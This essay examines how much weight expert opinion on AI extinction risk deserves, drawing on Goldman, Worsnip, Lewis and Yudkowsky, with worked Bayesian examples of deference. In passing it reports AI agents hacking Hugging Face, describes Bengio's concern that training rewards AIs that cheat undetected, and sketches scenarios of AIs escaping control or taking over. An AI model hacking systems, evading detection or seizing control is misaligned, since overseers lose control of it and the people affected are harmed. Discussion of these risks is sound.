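# How much weight expert opinion on AI risk deserves, and how longtermists have treated domain expertise

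## What is in dispute, and who could be an expert on AI risk?

Specialists of the same rank in the same field disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction. Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for work on the neural networks behind today's AI. Forlini (2026) reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. Evan Hubinger leads research at the AI company Anthropic on alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. Three weeks before that report, he had put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). A reader without training in the field cannot check either man's reasoning. Counting expert opinions helps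 little when the split is as close as in The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?*, where three of the five experts said no.

The two statements are also hard to compare, because LeCun described how worried he is, while Hubinger gave a probability with a time limit. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate, as Harford (2026) recounts in *The problem with P(doom)*. Axios notes that inside an AI company, a figure of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something without precedent. A figure used that way does not mean the same thing as a 10% chance of rain in a weather forecast.

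### The terms and the parties

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a comparably permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who now sits on its board, expects that if people built a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) without better alignment, they would permanently lose control of it. He wrote that "most people could die" in that event. If only a few powerless people survived, that would be an existential catastrophe but not extinction.

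Much of the early writing on such risks came from longtermists, who hold that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Riedener, in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, distinguishes this view from a stronger version, on which whether an act is right depends almost entirely on its consequences in the very distant future. He criticises the strong version but sets out the arithmetic that makes it attractive. If the far future could hold a septillion people (10²⁴), then an action with a one-in-a-billion chance (10⁻⁹) of affecting them affects 10¹⁵ people in expectation. On that reasoning, a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction outweighs almost any benefit to people now alive. Most longtermist organisations arose within effective altruism (EA), the movement that tries to do the most good with given resources.

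However, people don't need to be longtermists, or care about the far future at all, to care about Hubinger's figure of a 10% chance of dying within ten years. How likely extinction is also remains a factual question, whatever one's ethics.

Several groups have some claim to be heard on AI risk. Machine-learning (ML) researchers build or study current AI systems. AI safety researchers study how advanced AI could cause harm and how to prevent it. Many of them also do machine learning, so the two groups overlap. Superforecasters have a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts, on any subject. Philosophers and generalists, meaning researchers who write across fields without specialist training in each, produced much of the early analysis. Scholars of risk and society, such as economists, political scientists, epidemiologists and historians of war, have mostly studied other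 dangers, but their fields are relevant to AI risk.

Even people with a claim to forecasting skill disagree widely. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) contrasts two estimates. A group of nine forecasters gave a 30.5% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills most of humanity by 2200, while a study of superforecasters and other experts arrived at a 0.38% chance of extinction by the end of this century. The events and periods differ, but hardly enough to explain so large a gap.

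### Two ideas of an expert

Riedener writes that according to "many experts" AI poses one of the greatest extinction risks, and his note a few lines later cites a book by Toby Ord, a philosopher. Whether Ord is an expert on AI risk depends on what an expert is. Worsnip's *Deference to Experts* contrasts a status conception, on which an expert is anyone the public treats as an authority on a subject, with a reliability conception, on which an expert is someone with a dependable record of being right about it.

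Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, had drawn nearly the same distinction between reputational and objective experts. An objective expert holds more true beliefs and fewer false ones about the subject than the vast majority of people. The expert must also have a substantial body of true beliefs and the skill to reach true answers to new questions, because being slightly less wrong than everyone else is not enough.

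Each conception creates a problem for the advice to trust experts. Status is easy to see, but misinformed or biased people can acquire it. Reliability deserves trust, but an outsider can check a person's record only with some independent way of knowing the answers, and would then have little need of the expert. As a compromise, Worsnip suggests treating people with expert status as experts unless there are strong positive reasons to think them unreliable. This settles little about AI risk, since LeCun and Hinton both count as experts under it.

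Goldman also draws a more useful distinction between a field's primary questions, which its researchers ultimately want answered, and its secondary questions, which concern the existing evidence and arguments and what prominent researchers make of them. An expert in the strong sense knows a great deal about both, while an expert in the weak sense may know only about the secondary questions. Plenty of people, including some philosophers, know the arguments about AI and extinction thoroughly enough to be experts in the weak sense. Nobody can yet show strong expertise on the primary question of whether AI will cause human extinction. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested forecasters by pinning down their claims, setting a deadline and waiting, but Harford observes that this method is not wholly satisfactory for forecasts of human extinction.

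Thomas Grundmann, in another essay titled *Experts*, limits expertise to disciplines, sub-disciplines or still narrower tasks. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls it "epistemic trespassing" when specialists treat themselves as experts outside their own field. In *Fool's Expertise*, the software engineer Bryan Cantrill (2026) accuses Hinton of this. He recalls Hinton's advice in 2016 that nobody should train any more radiologists, and argues that Hinton went wrong because he did not know what radiologists do besides reading images. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, likewise sees little reason to think that staff at AI companies have broad knowledge of how the world works beyond their technical expertise.

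The charge is sound, but it applies to both sides. Building neural networks does not qualify Hinton to say that society would collapse or LeCun to say that it would cope.

### The parts of the extinction question

"Will AI cause human extinction?" joins at least four questions. What will AI systems be able to do, and when? Will they pursue goals that nobody intended? Will companies and governments deploy them anyway? Could humanity recover from the harm? For the route to extinction on which AI escapes human control, the probability is a product, where the vertical bar means "given":

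P(extinction) = P(capable systems) × P(unintended goals | capable systems) × P(deployment | both) × P(no recovery | all three)

Suppose two people agree on 0.8, 0.4 and 0.6 for the first three terms (the numbers are invented), but one puts the chance of no recovery at 0.1 and the other at 0.6. Their estimates come to about 2% and about 12%. Both could be outstanding ML researchers, but they disagree only about recovery, which training in machine learning doesn't cover. A full estimate would also have to include other routes, such as people using AI to design biological weapons, where the AI needs no goals of its own.

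ML researchers have the best claim to be heard on AI capabilities. They know how current systems work, and those inside the companies see new models early. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, argues that these company scientists often notice risks months before a model reaches the public (reported by 董 in *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？*). But researchers' knowledge has been tested only on existing systems. They are extrapolating when they give a date for human-level AI, meaning AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the date changes if they define the term differently.

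It is also only partly an extrapolation about computing. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) writes that people who expect superintelligence soon tend to believe that AI will do most of the work of building better AI within a few years, that this will quickly produce systems far beyond the most capable humans, and that the world will change radically very soon afterwards. He notes that each claim combines a direction with a speed. How fast an economy absorbs a technology is a question for economists and historians as much as for programmers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, rely on that kind of evidence in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), where they class AI with electricity and the internet as a transformative technology, not a separate species.

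Safety researchers and ML researchers study the same systems but draw opposite lessons about unintended goals. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts code and AI models. LeCun told Forlini that the agents did what people had asked, and he blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents. Bengio suspects that the companies' remedies for misaligned behaviour may hide the problem, because training can reward an AI that cheats without getting caught.

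Experiments can in principle settle such disputes about present systems, but the larger dispute is about systems that do not exist. After LeCun argued against Bengio in a public debate in 2023, a safety researcher wrote in *Munk AI debate* that the biggest source of the disagreement was probably technical. LeCun thinks he knows in outline how to make a subservient human-level AI, while the researcher thinks the same design would produce AIs that pursue their own interests with callous disregard for humanity. Neither has a human-level system to test. Technical skill matters most on this part of the question, yet skilled people still disagree about it.

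Whether people would deploy a dangerous system depends on competition, law and institutions. Political scientists and economists know most about these, yet ML researchers often comment on them. Bengio calls the race between the United States and China a struggle for domination, in Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*. Andrew Ng, who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, expects a more careful process and compares AI to aviation, where engineers found and fixed faults until aircraft became safe, in NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026). His comparison holds as long as people can still repair the next version after each failure, which those who warn of extinction doubt. Marcus is sceptical of their argument but offers some evidence for their side on deployment. He finds it terrifying that many people in the companies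 have found reasons to go on building a technology they believe to be dangerous. The history of other technologies also provides evidence about deployment, but it is hard to know which of them AI resembles.

AI researchers know least about recovery. Marcus points out that even a superintelligent machine with a motive to take over would need some way to annihilate the whole species, and he says he has never seen anyone in the opposing camp treat that step with sophistication. Biologists, epidemiologists and military historians could help. Steph Guerra, a biologist at the RAND Corporation, worries in the Mediafax article that tools for planning experiments could reduce the time and skill needed to make a dangerous pathogen. In 444's *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót* (2026), Hinton himself describes disasters well short of extinction, such as a worldwide power cut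 or a hack that brings down the global payment system for a week, and says that people would recover.

No discipline has measured how likely it is that events would go from there to the death of every human being. Every catastrophe that historians and epidemiologists have studied left survivors, which is some evidence that humanity is resilient. It is weaker evidence that humanity would survive an intelligent adversary that plans to prevent recovery, since none of those catastrophes involved one. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* that extinction estimates, unlike almost every other quantitative forecast people encounter, do not come from a validated model or method. The criticism is fair, especially for the part of the estimate that concerns recovery, and it applies to a confident estimate of zero as much as to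 a confident 10%.

### How the sides changed

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, published *Superintelligence*, which brought the warning to a wide public. Several prominent AI researchers dismissed it. In 2015 Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, compared the worry to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, argued in *MIT Technology Review* in 2016 that experts did not regard superintelligence as a threat. But even then AI researchers were divided. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, replied to Etzioni in the same magazine and took Bostrom's side.

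The balance shifted in 2023. Hinton resigned from Google, citing his age but also warning that the technology was increasingly dangerous. Digital Trends reported at the time that, when asked about AI wiping out humanity, he said it was "not inconceivable". Bengio thought that year's systems were nowhere near posing an existential risk but that more advanced ones could become catastrophic. LeCun called the fear of an AI takeover a projection of human nature onto machines. Ng has not changed his view either. He told a US Senate forum in 2023 that the extinction warnings were science fiction and said so again in September 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*).

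Bostrom published on AI extinction risk while leading figures in the AI industry were still making fun of the idea. This chronology is evidence against a popular account, given in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Ball, 2026), that the industry itself imposed the extinction story. That account may fit parts of the recent publicity.

"Philosophers against ML experts" therefore describes the dispute of 2014 to 2016 better than the present one. Hinton's and Bengio's warnings show that some people who understand the technology take the danger seriously. They do not show that the danger is large, because the two men know most about AI's capabilities and, less securely, its goals. Hinton's view is also not the most pessimistic. He told interviewers in November 2026 that he does not consider himself a doomer, in the sense of someone convinced that AI will exterminate humanity. Philosophers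 no longer all agree with Bostrom. Carissa Véliz, who teaches philosophy at Oxford, has a simpler explanation for the spread of predictions, which is that "we are clueless", and she thinks the superforecasters' low figures are probably closer to the truth than the high ones.

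## When should an outsider defer to an expert?

Levy (2024) observes in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that nobody has time to master more than a few subjects. Most people will therefore form their view of AI risk partly by deference, which means adopting another person's opinion, or moving towards it, because that person holds it. This is easy when the specialists agree but hard when a reader hears them contradict each other, as LeCun and Hubinger do. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that a reader in that position could still gather: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests and track records.

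### Five kinds of evidence about experts

Most premises in a technical argument are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that an outsider cannot tell whether they are true. She can still see whether the experts answer each other's objections. If one expert rebuts everything the other says and the other never answers the rebuttals, she has some reason to think that the first knows more and is more likely to be right. Goldman warns against giving much weight to speed and polish, because trained debaters and well-coached witnesses have both. Someone who watched LeCun and Bengio debate AI risk in 2023 could have counted the objections each left unanswered, but would have learned little from which man sounded more confident.

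The outsider can also ask how many other experts take each side. Surveys of AI researchers can measure this, but they don't show who reached an opinion independently and who picked it up from a colleague. On Goldman's account, credentials are also a form of agreement, because established members of a field award them to people who have learned its methods and accept its basic findings. But credentials can't help an outsider choose between LeCun and Hinton or Bengio, who all shared the same prize, and no university offers a credential in forecasting extinction.

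An expert's interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 analysis of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A bias shared by a whole field troubles him more, because an outsider can hardly see it and agreement among colleagues is then weaker evidence. In AI, people who warn of extinction and people who dismiss it both often owe their salaries or reputations to the field, so interests help an outsider choose between them only if they are clearly stronger on one side.

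Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, and that outsiders can sometimes check them without knowing the subject, because anyone may later be able to assess a claim that only experts can assess now. Predicting whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130 takes astronomy, but anyone there on that day can look up and see. Outsiders can therefore identify people who were repeatedly right in advance, and those people can vouch for others whose records nobody has checked. Outsiders can check forecasts of AI capabilities this way within a few years, but nobody could check a forecast of extinction after it came true.

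### When a second opinion counts

Goldman used probability theory to show that whether ten experts are better evidence than one depends on how the other nine formed their opinions.

Suppose an outsider starts with a 2% credence (a degree of belief expressed as a probability) that AI will cause human extinction this century. An expert then asserts that it will. Suppose also that such an expert would assert the claim 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false, so she is four times likelier to assert it if it is true. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then multiplies the outsider's odds by four:

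- Before hearing anyone, the odds are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49.
- After one expert, they are 4 to 49, which is a probability of about 7.5%.
- After a second, independent expert with the same reliability, they are 16 to 49, or about 25%.

Now suppose that the second expert merely repeats whatever the first one says. He would have made the same assertion whether or not it was true, so his agreement multiplies the odds by one and the probability stays at 7.5%. A thousand such followers would leave it there as well. In general, if X has already asserted a hypothesis H, Y's agreement adds something only if

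P(Y asserts H | X asserts H, and H is true) > P(Y asserts H | X asserts H, and H is false)

Even if Y sometimes disagrees with X, his agreement adds no evidence if he would agree 80% of the time whether X is right or wrong. If he would agree 90% of the time when X is right and 60% of the time when X is wrong, his agreement multiplies the odds that X is right by 1.5, which raises the probability from 7.5% to about 11%. How much Bengio's warning adds to Hinton's therefore depends on how likely Bengio would have been to disagree if Hinton had been wrong.

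The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that outsiders could assume experts' views were independent unless they had evidence otherwise. Goldman replied that people in one field very often learn from the same third parties, even if they never influence each other directly. Worsnip reports a better objection from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, that total dependence is implausible because experts check at least some of each other's work before passing it on. Her objection is fair, but it only moves the outsider from the 7.5% case towards the 11% case, and the outsider can't tell how far.

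In *When experts disagree*, David Coady denies that dependent opinions are always worthless and argues that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. A simple case supports him. If an outsider has no idea whether X is any good, but Y is a shrewd judge of researchers and has decided to follow X, then Y's choice is evidence about X. Y's agreement should therefore raise the outsider's credence in X's view, even though Y never looked at the evidence on AI. Y satisfies the inequality above because he is more likely to have chosen X if X tends to be right. Goldman's formula still holds, but a follower's agreement can be evidence even when he only repeats what the expert says.

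The same arithmetic applies when experts disagree. With the 80% and 20% figures, an expert who denies the claim divides the odds by four, so one expert for and one against return the outsider to her initial 2%. In practice, experts tend to give probabilities instead of flat assertions, and pooling those takes other formulas. But when equally good experts split, the outsider's conclusion still depends heavily on what she believed beforehand.

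### Replacing one's own reasons, or adding to them

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski thinks that treating an expert's opinion as one piece of evidence among others, as this section has so far, gives it too little weight. If someone is more likely than I am to get the truth, she writes, the conscientious thing to do is to "let the other person stand in for me" and adopt that person's belief. Jäger and Malfatti (2020), who quote her in *The social fabric of understanding*, trace the idea to Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. Raz holds that the point of an authority is to help people act on good reasons more reliably than they would by deciding for themselves, so its directives replace their own reasons. For example, a patient following a prescription takes the dose the doctor chose instead of averaging it with her own guess.

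Worsnip gives the usual argument for deferring to the expert and setting aside one's other evidence. An outsider has to weigh that evidence with her own judgment, which is worse than the expert's, and people tend to trust their own judgment too much. A perfect reasoner might give the evidence the small weight it deserves, but real people might do better to ignore it.

Lackey objects that experts sometimes say absurd things. If an outsider may reject an obviously absurd statement, then her own reasons must still count, and the expert's word is evidence that other evidence can outweigh. Worsnip finds this objection more convincing against a lone expert than against a near-consensus, since scientific truths can be very counterintuitive. Apparent absurdity is also a weak guide on AI risk, where some people find talk of extinction absurd and others think it absurd to be unconcerned.

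The disagreement between Zagzebski and Lackey matters more when the outsider is nearly as reliable as the expert. Suppose that a claim is true exactly when a certain argument for it is sound, and that the prior chance of this is 50%. An expert judges such arguments correctly 90% of the time and an outsider 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The expert calls the argument unsound, but the outsider finds it convincing. If the outsider replaces her judgment with the expert's, she should give the claim a 10% chance. If she combines the two judgments, the odds are 0.6 × 0.1 to 0.4 × 0.9, or 1 to 6, which is about 14%. But if the outsider is right 85% of the time, combining them gives about 39%. The choice between the two views therefore matters little for most of the public but a great deal for well-read amateurs, including many of the philosophers and generalists who write about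 AI.

Amateurs may overrate their own competence. Worsnip thinks that people without the necessary training make a mistake when they try to work out from raw climate data whether humans are warming the planet, even if they reach the right answer. Below some level of competence, adding one's own judgment makes the result worse.

Zagzebski's advice is of little use when several people qualify as authorities and disagree. The philosopher Michael Huemer says that the public should then suspend judgment, because amateurs will not settle a question that specialists could not. Worsnip adds that choosing the experts who already share one's view is a clear case of motivated reasoning. Huemer is right that amateurs have no grounds for confidence when experts are divided. But voters and officials still have to act, and suspending judgment about whether AI will kill everyone gives them a reason to be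 cautious, because it does not mean treating the chance as negligible.

An expert on the facts can also lack special authority on questions of value. Worsnip's example is a climate scientist, who has no special authority on what the living owe future generations. Likewise, an ML researcher may know better than anyone how risky a system is, but has no special authority on how much risk the public should accept in exchange for the benefits.

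Jäger and Malfatti think philosophers have focused too much on how authorities pass on beliefs, because good authorities also help people understand a subject. On AI, that help may be more valuable than the beliefs themselves. An outsider who learns that LeCun and his critics disagree about whether one particular design would stay obedient knows something she could not have worked out from their probability estimates.

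### Experts who doubt themselves

Hinton qualified his 10% figure by saying that nobody really knows how to estimate the risk. In one sense, an outsider should not discount an expert for saying this, though the usual formal account of deference makes it hard to see why.

Under a rule called Reflection, an outsider who learns that an expert gives a claim some probability adopts that probability. This works for a good weather forecast or the odds at roulette, but it fails with experts who doubt their own expertise. Suppose Alice wants to defer to whichever of two researchers, Bob or Carol, is the real expert. Bob is 80% sure that he is the expert and gives Carol the other 20%. If Alice supposes that Bob is the expert, she must be 100% certain of it under that supposition, but Reflection requires her to adopt Bob's 80% instead, so she cannot consistently follow the rule.

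Kevin Dorst, Ben Levinstein, Bernhard Salow and their co-authors repaired the rule in *Deference Done Better*. They begin with decisions. To defer to someone, on their account, is to prefer using her probabilities to one's own when making decisions, while keeping one's own goals. This leads to a weaker rule that they call Total Trust:

If you learn that the expert's estimate of something is at least t, your own estimate should be at least t.

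Here t can be any number, and the same holds with "at most" in place of "at least". Suppose an outsider thinks an AI system is equally likely to be controllable or not, and knows that a researcher with better evidence would give "controllable" a 90% chance if it were true and a 20% chance if it were false. If the researcher says 90%, the outsider can be certain that the system is controllable, because the researcher would otherwise have said 20%. The outsider has then moved in the researcher's direction but past the researcher's own estimate, which Total Trust allows and Reflection doesn't.

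The philosophers also proved that, when there are finitely many possibilities, three attitudes toward an expert are equivalent: totally trusting the expert, preferring to use the expert's probabilities for every decision, and expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as your own on every reasonable measure. A measure is reasonable if people expect their best score when they report what they really believe.

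Suppose a researcher puts the chance of human-level AI within three years at 70%, but thinks there is a 20% chance that her more sceptical colleagues have better judgment. If she has reasoned well, her 70% already accounts for that 20% chance. An outsider who lowers the figure again because she sounded unsure counts the same doubt twice. Hinton's caveat is therefore no reason to shrink his 10% towards zero, if 10% really is his probability. If it is shorthand for "I don't know", as Axios found such figures sometimes are inside AI companies, the rule cannot be applied.

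Total Trust can also be limited to one subject. An outsider might prefer an ML researcher's probabilities for decisions that depend on what AI will be able to do, and her own or an epidemiologist's for decisions that depend on whether humanity could recover. But the rule only describes what it means to trust a given expert after hearing their opinion. The outsider still has to choose the expert, and Total Trust in Hinton alone doesn't determine what she should believe once she has also heard LeCun.

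### Whether a good argument makes the expert unnecessary

Rationalists have long considered the same questions. Their community grew up around Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning and overlaps with EA. Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, was one of the earliest writers to warn that AI could destroy humanity. In *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007), he argues that someone who knows an expert's full argument learns very little more from the fact that an expert makes it.

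He imagines a famous geologist and a delinquent fourteen-year-old who make equally surprising claims about rocks. With nothing else to go on, a listener should believe the geologist and doubt the boy. Then both produce full technical cases, the cases are equally good, and the references check out. Now the geologist has at most a minor advantage. Yudkowsky explains this with a chain of causes: the truth of a claim tends to produce good arguments for it, and good arguments lead experts to believe it. Anyone who can observe the middle link directly no longer needs the last one:

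P(truth | argument, expert's belief) = P(truth | argument)

His analogy is a pavement that a sprinkler makes slippery. The sprinkler runs for 10% of the night, and while it runs there is a 90% chance that the pavement is slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should put it at 90%, and learning that it is also night should not change that estimate.

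The equation follows from the chain, but Yudkowsky states that it assumes a listener who can understand the technical argument. To anyone else, the argument is just "impressive noises". He also concedes that authority always keeps some weight, even for a competent listener. A better authority is more likely to know of any evidence on the other side, and some steps in an argument depend on intuitions that take decades to acquire.

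These concessions cover most of what an outsider faces on AI risk. The listener who judges arguments correctly 60% of the time observes only her own impression of the argument, not its quality, which is why the expert's verdict could lower her confidence to 14% even though she found the argument convincing. Experts may also have evidence that never appears in the argument, such as the behaviour of a company's unreleased models, and their beliefs are then further evidence about the truth. Zagzebski's view that authority makes the listener's own reasons irrelevant is roughly right for listeners who can't judge the argument, while Yudkowsky's nearly opposite view, that the argument makes the authority irrelevant, is roughly right for those who can.

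Most people have some ability to assess the argument for AI risk, but how much varies from one step to the next. Someone with no training in machine learning can assess the claim that a system would usually achieve its goal better if nobody switched it off, but they would need training to judge whether current methods would produce a system that pursues goals in that way.

Even a competent listener may not notice what an argument leaves out. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues in its afterthoughts that nobody in the early or mid-2000s could reasonably have been very confident of a fast take-off, meaning a sudden jump from roughly human-level AI to something far more capable. The reason it gives is that proponents had not yet addressed many possible arguments for a slower take-off. When other people later published such arguments,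 a number of readers became much more sympathetic to slow take-offs, though the post does not claim that there is now a consensus against fast ones. A reader in 2005 could have checked every step of the original case and still been overconfident. Yudkowsky's remark about unknown counterevidence describes this danger, but in 2005 there was hardly any established authority on take-off speeds to consult instead.

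### How modest to be

Gregory Lewis, a researcher on biological risks, thought that rationalists and effective altruists trusted their own judgment far too much. He argues in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) that people should give their own conviction no more weight than the conviction of any other equally reliable person.

Lewis's main argument concerns two equally good judges, Adam and Beatrice, who have shared all their evidence on whether a tree is an oak. Adam says 80% and Beatrice says 40%. Oliver, a bystander who knows nothing about trees, has no reason to favour either of them, so he should settle on 60%. Adam and Beatrice know everything Oliver knows about their reliability, so Lewis thinks they should settle on 60% too. If Adam then moves back towards 80% because the leaf shapes still look convincing to him, he counts that evidence twice, because his original 80%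 already reflected it. When the other person is a real expert, the outsider should move almost all the way to the expert's view. Lewis compares this to having a sundial and an atomic clock, where the sundial adds nothing once you have read the clock.

He recognises that simple averaging is not always correct, and gives an example from the computer scientist Hal Finney. Two coins both land heads. One person sees the first coin, the other sees the second, and each reports a 50% chance that both are heads. The average is 50%, but the right answer is 100%, because anyone who had seen tails would have said zero. People with different evidence can therefore jointly support a higher probability than any of them gave. This does not apply to Adam and Beatrice, because they have already shared their evidence.

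Lewis also appeals to the wisdom of crowds. If people's errors are independent, the average of 10 guesses has about a third of the typical error of one guess, and the average of 100 has a tenth. Goldman's point about followers applies here too. If half the variance in everyone's error comes from a common source, averaging even infinitely many guesses reduces the typical error by only about 30%.

Modest people can unintentionally make double counting worse. Suppose Adam announces 80%. Beatrice's own judgment is 40%, but she partly defers to Adam and announces 60%. Charlie independently arrives at 40%. The three independent judgments average about 53%, but the announced figures of 80%, 60% and 40% average 60%, because Beatrice's figure already includes some of Adam's opinion. Lewis recommends that people keep two numbers, one for their own judgment and one for what they believe all things considered,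 and usually announce the first. In the comments on *In defence of epistemic modesty*, Claire Zabel calls these "impressions" and "beliefs" and would like people to state both. Forecasts of AI risk have the same problem. If Hubinger's figure already allows for Hinton's, an outsider who averages the two counts Hinton's opinion more than once.

Another commenter simulated a crowd that guesses a cow's weight one person at a time, with each person blending a private observation with the average so far. The more the members deferred to the average, the more slowly the crowd approached the truth. But until deference in the group reached about 78%, each individual did better by simply copying the average. The commenter had not published the simulation, and the exact figure depends on its assumptions, but it illustrates a real conflict, because deference helps the person who defers and deprives everyone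 else of a fresh observation. Lewis accepts this and wants researchers to keep arguing for their own impressions, even against a consensus they believe is probably right.

Critics have also asked whether modesty refutes itself. Most philosophers who study disagreement reject a view as strong as Lewis's, so a modest person should apparently defer to them and become less modest. A comment on *In defence of epistemic modesty distillation*, a later summary of the essay, makes this objection. Lewis answers that milder views run into similar loops, and he proposes to be modest about everything except modesty. This exemption is awkward, as he more or less admits. Still, the objection shows only that nobody can apply the rule without limit, and it gives Adam no reason to think that he judges trees better than Beatrice does.

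### When incentives let an outsider do better

Yudkowsky attacked this kind of modesty in a short book, *Inadequate Equilibria*, also published in autumn 2017. He argues that incentives determine when people should think they may be able to do something unusually well. If the price of a heavily traded share is obviously wrong, anyone who notices can make money by trading on it, and the trading corrects the price. An amateur should therefore not expect to judge the share's value better than the market does. Many institutions have no comparable way to correct their mistakes.

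Yudkowsky sorts the causes of failure into three groups. In the first, the people who make a decision are not the ones who benefit if it is right. In the second, the people who know about a problem can't get credible information to those who could act on it. The third, which he considers the most important, consists of bad Nash equilibria, in which nobody gains by changing course alone, although everybody would gain by changing together. For example, researchers might all prefer a better way of publishing, but each would harm their own career by adopting it first.

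*Inadequate Equilibria* does not give amateurs a general licence to ignore experts. *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot*, a post that summarises the book's thesis, takes its lesson to be that people should examine the incentives case by case, because general maxims about how far to trust experts do more harm than good. Yudkowsky himself warns in *Living in an Inadequate World* that modelling where society fails is perilous. A *Book review* (2017) on the blog Bayesian Investor adds that people who claim to have spotted such failures should have decent evidence that they are better than average at spotting them.

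The book's examples are less impressive than its theory. In the main one, Yudkowsky concluded from reading economics blogs that the Bank of Japan's policy was costing the country trillions of dollars. He reports that new leadership later adopted the policy he favoured and that real growth reached 2.3%. But growth after a policy change can have many causes, and Lewis points out that Yudkowsky had taken the argument from a recognised authority. He had chosen between experts, which is easier than outdoing all of them. In another example, Yudkowsky treated a medical problem with imported Nizoral, an antifungal drug. A commenter replied that doctors often treat the most likely cause and count on the patient to come back if the treatment fails. A patient who knows that it has failed has important information that the doctor lacked.

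In his reply to a commenter, Lewis reduces the dispute to two claims: that on a fair number of questions the apparent experts are so badly placed to find the truth that a careful outsider could do better, and that the outsider can tell which questions those are. He doubts the second. The contrarians people most admire seem to him to be right more often than chance but wrong more often than not. When one of them attacks a consensus, he thinks everyone should become less sure of it without adopting the contrarian's view.

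He also asks anyone who dismisses a body of experts, "How are you better?" A field may have a poor record of prediction, but that does not help a critic whose record is no better. Ideological bias may distort economics, but it distorts amateur economics too. Even drug companies find it easier to get favourable results when the drug works. The earlier arithmetic supports him. If bad incentives make an expert equally likely to assert a claim whether it is true or false, the assertion multiplies the odds by one instead of four, so an outsider who began at 2% should stay at 2%. She should go lower only if the incentives make experts less likely to assert the claim when it is true than when it is false, which is much harder to show. People who think that AI companies profit from talk of extinction therefore have a reason to disregard the companies' warnings, but they need separate evidence to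 conclude that the danger is small.

Neither side won the argument about whose approach had worked better. One commenter said Yudkowsky and his circle had a very strong record, while Lewis saw one big success, on AI, and little else. Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, credited Yudkowsky with several striking successes but thought he overestimated how often institutions and academic fields go wrong. Shulman advised looking for the good reasons that usually lie behind an established practice before concluding that there are none. He thought Yudkowsky had done this for the interpretation of quantum mechanics but not for nutrition. Shulman's position seems the most sensible of the three, and it requires more work than following a rule about modesty or a theory of broken institutions.

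### Which experts to be modest towards

In the same discussion, one commenter wrote that he had found many AI researchers' arguments about AI risk very weak. He asked why he shouldn't stop treating them as his equals on the subject, as everyone would with a person who denied an elementary truth of logic. Lewis answered that a typical crank reasons in the same way. He becomes convinced of an error in mathematics, finds that mathematicians disagree, and concludes that they are fools. Someone who disagrees with the specialists should first lose confidence in his own reasons. Denying elementary logic is different because almost everyone else rejects the denial. No such agreement exists about AI and extinction, so Lewis's argument is stronger. He was also willing to move his own view towards that of the sceptical researchers.

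But his rule requires the outsider to know who the specialists are. Lewis describes someone in the early 1940s who wonders whether a bomb could be vastly more powerful than any existing one. Experts on explosives would have said no, while the physicists of the Manhattan Project would have said yes. The outsider needed to know some physics to see that the question belonged to physics. Shulman makes the more general point that judging who is whose equal takes a great deal of information and often requires studying the subject itself. The same problem arises when ML researchers and AI safety researchers disagree about extinction risk.

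Lewis suggests looking at who changes their mind when the two groups talk. If explosives experts had met the physicists and been persuaded, that would have been informative. This test gives some support to the warnings about AI, since Hinton and Bengio came to accept them, while LeCun and Ng did not. But new AI systems may have done more than any argument to persuade Hinton and Bengio.

A more promising idea, which Lewis credits to discussions with Eric Drexler, is to work out for oneself how a question breaks down into parts, and defer to experts only on the parts. Astronomers once declared space travel infeasible. They agreed with the early rocket scientists about how much acceleration it would take, but had no expertise on whether anyone could produce it. An outsider who separated those two questions would have known whom to ask about each. An outsider could likewise consult different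 specialists on each of the four parts of the extinction question.

One weakness of deferring in parts is that whoever draws up the list of questions can influence the answer. An outsider who leaves out the chance that people notice the danger and intervene in time will overestimate the risk, and one who leaves out engineered pathogens will underestimate it. She can reduce this problem by showing the list to people who disagree about the conclusion. For a question such as whether humanity would recover, where nobody has clear expertise, Lewis's fallback is to imagine many equally reasonable people studying it and ask whether they would end up agreeing with her. Anyone who is nearly certain either way about recovery should doubt that these people would agree.

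## What do AI researchers say about the risk of extinction?

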